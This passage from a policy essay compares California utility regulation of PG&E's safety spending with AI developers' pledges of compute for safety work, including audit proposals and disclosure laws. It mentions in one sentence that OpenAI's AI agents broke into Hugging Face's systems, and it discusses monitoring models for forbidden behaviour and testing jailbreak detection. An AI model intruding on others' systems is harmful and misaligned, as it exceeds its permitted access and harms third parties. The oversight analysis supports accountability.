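|---|---|---|
| The 100 units held at the time of the pledge | 20 units | 50% above the pledge |
| The 1,000 units held four years later | 200 units | 85% below the pledge |

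The two experts who examined PG&E's pipeline accounts also agreed about the spending and disagreed about the baseline. Unlike PG&E, OpenAI could have prevented the disagreement by writing one more sentence.

An auditor could establish the company's compute holdings on a single date from contracts and invoices, but a pledge tied to them would cover a smaller share of the company's work every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing resources, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. A pledge tied to current holdings would keep pace with that growth, but nobody would know the amount in advance.

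The base also affects the evidence against OpenAI. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is a share of the company's compute. For the invented developer in its fourth year, 2 percent would be 20 units, the entire original pledge. This probably does not help OpenAI, because the team lasted only about ten months and Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

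The promise was also ambiguous about timing. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. For the invented developer, that is the difference between running 20 units for four years and running only 5. The source also said that most of the compute might have come in the fourth year. By then, 20 units would be only 2 percent of the invented developer's compute, a much smaller share than the promise suggested.

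A count of chips can mislead too. If a safety team gets 20 of a company's 100 chips, but those 20 are old and run at a third of the speed of the rest, the team has less than 8 percent of the computing power.

The CPUC wrote rules for questions like these when it made PG&E's shareholders pay for $850 million of pipeline work, so the outstanding amount was clear when PG&E fell $30 million short.

### What have developers promised since?

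Most of what developers have published since 2023 describes their use of resources without promising any particular level.

OpenAI published another 20 percent figure in August 2026. The month before, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded partly by expanding the automated monitoring of its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the compute used for the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that it covers. This figure is not comparable to the 2023 pledge, because it is a share of the monitored inference only. If that inference took up a tenth of the company's compute, the monitoring would take up 2 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports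 that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman also said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to monitoring and alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. "A lot" is too vague for an auditor to compare with any other figure.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is more than OpenAI told the senators, but it is a company's own estimate for a single week. The figure does not commit Anthropic to a minimum,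 and Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

The same difficulty arises with money. In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation committed $25 billion to health and to protection against AI risks, without saying how much each would get. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out capability levels at which the company will add protections but does not set a budget for those protections.

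Promises are easier to check when the money goes to someone outside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*), and the network can confirm whether the money arrived. When a developer promises compute to its own staff, nobody outside receives anything, so only the company knows how much they actually got.

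### Do the new laws require a figure?

The main AI safety laws do not require developers to report what they spend on safety. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, which also has an observer monitoring PG&E. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, imposes similar duties. A company can comply with both laws by describing what it does, without stating how much money, staff or compute it devotes to safety.

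Anthropic supported several of these state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers that sign it agree to give appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute, to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. The code doesn't specify amounts, so an official could ask a developer to justify its allocation but would have no authorized amount to compare it with.

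Securities filings are a more promising place for a safety spending figure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not the amount spent on safety research. If a developer chose to publish that amount in such a filing, it would be more trustworthy than the same number in a blog post, because investors could sue if it were materially false. But investors care about their returns, and they might not object if a developer spent less on safety than it had promised.

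### Which parts of the utility check exist?

| What the check relies on | For PG&E | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| A stated amount | Authorized in a rate case, or imputed later | A few voluntary promises |
| A fixed baseline | The rate decision | Unclear, as in OpenAI's pledge |
| Spending codes set in advance | Major work categories | The company's own definitions |
| Legal access to records | The CPUC can inspect them at any time | Mostly with the company's consent |
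| A measure of the work done | Miles, poles, inspections | Some dated goals |
| An opposing party with its own expert | Cal Advocates, TURN | None with a formal role |
| A consequence | Disallowance, refund or fine | Mostly damage to its reputation |

The main difference is where the money comes from. PG&E's comes from captive customers, whose rates the CPUC sets on the assumption that the company will do certain work. AI developers' money comes mostly from investors and from customers who can go elsewhere, and their safety promises are voluntary. When the Superalignment team got less compute than it expected, no regulator could reduce customers' bills in response.

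OpenAI's researchers may have the best claim to have been misled. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool," so some of his colleagues may have stayed because of it. Breaking a promise to employees harms them, but a rate regulator is not set up to deal with that harm.

#### Records and categories

A developer probably has better raw data than PG&E did in the 1990s, because computers can log which job ran on which chips and for how long. Some developers rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, so those companies' invoices may provide outside evidence of the total.

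AI developers have no agreed set of categories for safety spending. Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent are shares of different totals, and one covers safety research while the other covers monitoring. This mismatch is worse than the one between PG&E's wildfire plans and its rate case accounts, because those at least came from the same company. A regulator could prevent it by issuing a standard form before developers start counting their safety spending.

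#### Work done

Anthropic publishes something that resembles a utility's count of completed work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system by January 1, 2027 for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic reported finishing on October 6, after comparing the system with bounty programs it had run between April and September.

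This is better evidence than a compute share, because it describes a result and the test for it. Keeping the old wording also makes it harder to lower a target unnoticed. The weakness is that Anthropic chose the goal, decided how hard to make it, designed the comparison and graded the result. A developer could also complete every item on such a list while neglecting a danger it left out.

#### Someone on the other side

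The CPUC gets much of its best information from PG&E's opponents, such as Cal Advocates and TURN, which can send the company written questions and present their own testimony.

The senators who wrote to OpenAI had no comparable procedure. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI was abandoning the pledge. A lawyer for a consumer group would have asked for it either way, along with the total it was a percentage of and the compute used in each quarter, and could have gone to a judge if the answer was incomplete.

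Without such powers, the public has learned about OpenAI's compute mainly from employees talking to journalists. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. They agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent, but one disputed the others' account of the team's problems, saying the problems went back to its beginnings. Overland had PG&E's budget papers, but outsiders have no allocation records from OpenAI to check these accounts against.

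Anthropic also assesses its own progress in a new annual report, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report ends with comments from the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. The trust may be independent-minded, but it is part of the company's governance, whereas Cal Advocates exists to argue against utilities' requests.

#### Consequences

California's SB 53 could indirectly enforce a spending promise. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer committed in its framework to use a set share of its compute for safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if it missed that target. But the law does not require developers to include a target, and the risk of a penalty gives them a reason to leave it out.

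The penalty might also be too small. The New Yorker estimated that the compute OpenAI pledged could be worth more than a billion dollars. A developer that saved that much by breaking a similar promise could pay the maximum penalty hundreds of times and still save money. Refund rules for utilities avoid this problem by taking back whatever the company did not spend, but an AI developer has no captive customers to refund. A law could instead make the developer transfer the shortfall to outside safety researchers, who would need access to suitable models and chips to use the money.

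### How could outsiders audit a developer?

Two kinds of outside access already exist or are planned, and both depend on the developer's consent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not study safety spending, but the terms of its access show what an outside auditor can expect. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

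METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they cannot judge it. Anthropic's reason is fair, since details of how a company allocates its chips could help competitors. Utilities also keep some information confidential, but the other parties in a CPUC proceeding can usually read confidential documents if they agree not to disclose them, so an opposing expert can check the calculation even when the public cannot.

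Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the division of compute. Their role would resemble that of the court-appointed monitor who found that PG&E was clearing trees in the wrong places. However, that monitor had the judge's backing, and PG&E could not dismiss him. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorses independent assessments in general terms.

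#### A proposal for verified disclosures

The most detailed proposal for checking compute comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers regularly publish breakdowns of their compute use, verified by an independent auditor. The developer would log each job's user, chip type and running time. It would convert different chips into a common unit, so that a safety team's hours on old chips would not count the same as hours on newer ones. Software and people would then sort the jobs into categories, and the developer would publish the totals.

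Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an example disclosure, before and after a shift away from research that makes AI more capable:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that advances capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The missing 1 or 2 percent appears to be customer use that the company also trains on.)

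Even in this simple example, the safety share depends on its definition. In the first column, safety and other non-capabilities research uses 4 percent of all compute, but about 6 percent of research compute. Including the checks for misuse raises the share to 8 percent of all compute. A developer could publish any of these three figures as its safety share.

The example also shows that a limit on capabilities research does not by itself shift much compute to safety research. Of the 45 percentage points that the company takes from capabilities, 32 go to customers. Larsen and Dean mainly want to slow AI development, and for that purpose it matters little where the compute goes instead.

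Their strict rule for classifying jobs counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also makes the model safer. They admit that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases. The strict rule is still sensible, because a company under a cap will want to label as much of its work as possible as safety.

Hidden or mislabeled compute is a harder problem. In supplements to the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic method would be unreliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the method could show whether a company had roughly kept to a 20 percent cap on capabilities research, but it could not verify a safety share of 4 percent, because the possible error would be larger than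 the share itself.

Outside estimates of compute could make cheating harder. In a brief on verifying advanced AI, the United Nations (2025) noted that compute is measurable and that few companies have much of it, and judged that outsiders could verify its amount and allocation now or in the near future. Epoch AI already estimates how much the largest developers use. An estimate of the total might reveal that a company left out an entire data center, but it could not reveal that a company labeled a product experiment as safety research.

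#### Should a law set the share?

Larsen and Dean's disclosures could also support a legal minimum. AI Futures Project's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules on how companies divide their compute, including a minimum share for safety research whose results others can see. It also considered limiting the risk each company may create, which would reward a company for choosing safer methods, however much it spends on them. The group thought this limit would be ideal if well run. But risk estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or hostile government could misuse it more easily.

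California's utility regulators face the same choice between measuring the risk they care about and counting completed work. They have ended up doing both, with work units that anyone can check and risk scores that PG&E has repeatedly revised. AI regulators would start with weaker risk scores than PG&E's. Small fires happen often enough to test a model of fire danger, but there is no equally good record for testing a model of the worst AI risks.

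### The case against spending targets

A developer that has to reach a safety spending target can relabel other work as safety. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects," according to Tech Brew. A project to stop a chatbot from giving wrong answers makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company short of its target would have good reason to count it. PG&E could change which pipe-coating jobs counted as capital, and safety research is much harder to define than pipe coating.

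Targets can also encourage waste. A team with compute left over at the end of a quarter could use it up by rerunning old experiments at a larger scale. If researchers found a way to run the same experiment on half the chips, the company's reported safety share would fall, even though its models would be no less safe. Refund rules create the same budget problem for an efficient utility. But Kahn's account suggests that waste was not the danger at OpenAI in 2023, because the Superalignment team's plans required more chips than it had.

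A more basic objection is that some safety work cannot be separated from other research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models. One technique is to improve the reward models that grade a system's behavior during training, which can make the system both more honest and better at its tasks. If OpenAI counted the entire training run as safety work, it could meet almost any spending target. Under Larsen and Dean's strict rule, it would get no credit and would appear to spend less on safety than a company that had a separate safety team but ignored its work.

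Some precautions use hardly any compute. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. The company said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delay. Very little of that would appear in a table of safety spending, because OpenAI mainly gave up work it would otherwise have done. As with PG&E's fast-trip settings, spending is a poor measure of how much such a precaution achieves.

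Nobody knows the right percentage either. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes that developers commit 25 percent of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on ECI, an index of AI capability. The trigger is a good idea because it fixes the terms before the company faces the cost. The 25 percent figure is much weaker, because it comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety, and ptd calls the target obviously insufficient. A utility's authorized amount at least starts with an estimate of how many poles need inspecting and what each inspection costs.

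There is still an argument for settling on a share early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during a period of rapid progress. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long progress can be delayed. One of the simple rules Gan tested was to commit to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works. This had little downside unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. That exception is a problem because such work is the hardest to classify.

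In the same model, moving compute from customers to safety and doing most of the safety work early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. When Gan assumed a starting risk of 25 percent, the chance fell to 14 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, so they aren't evidence that a real company would get similar results. But they suggest that any pledge should specify timing, because a company that left its safety work until the fourth year could deliver everything it promised after the period when the work would have done the most good.

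Regulators could also test some safeguards directly, without first agreeing on what counts as safety spending. For example, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. An outside tester could plant examples of forbidden behavior and record how many the system caught and how quickly staff responded. This would be similar to how the court's monitor checked the work of PG&E's tree inspectors in the field.
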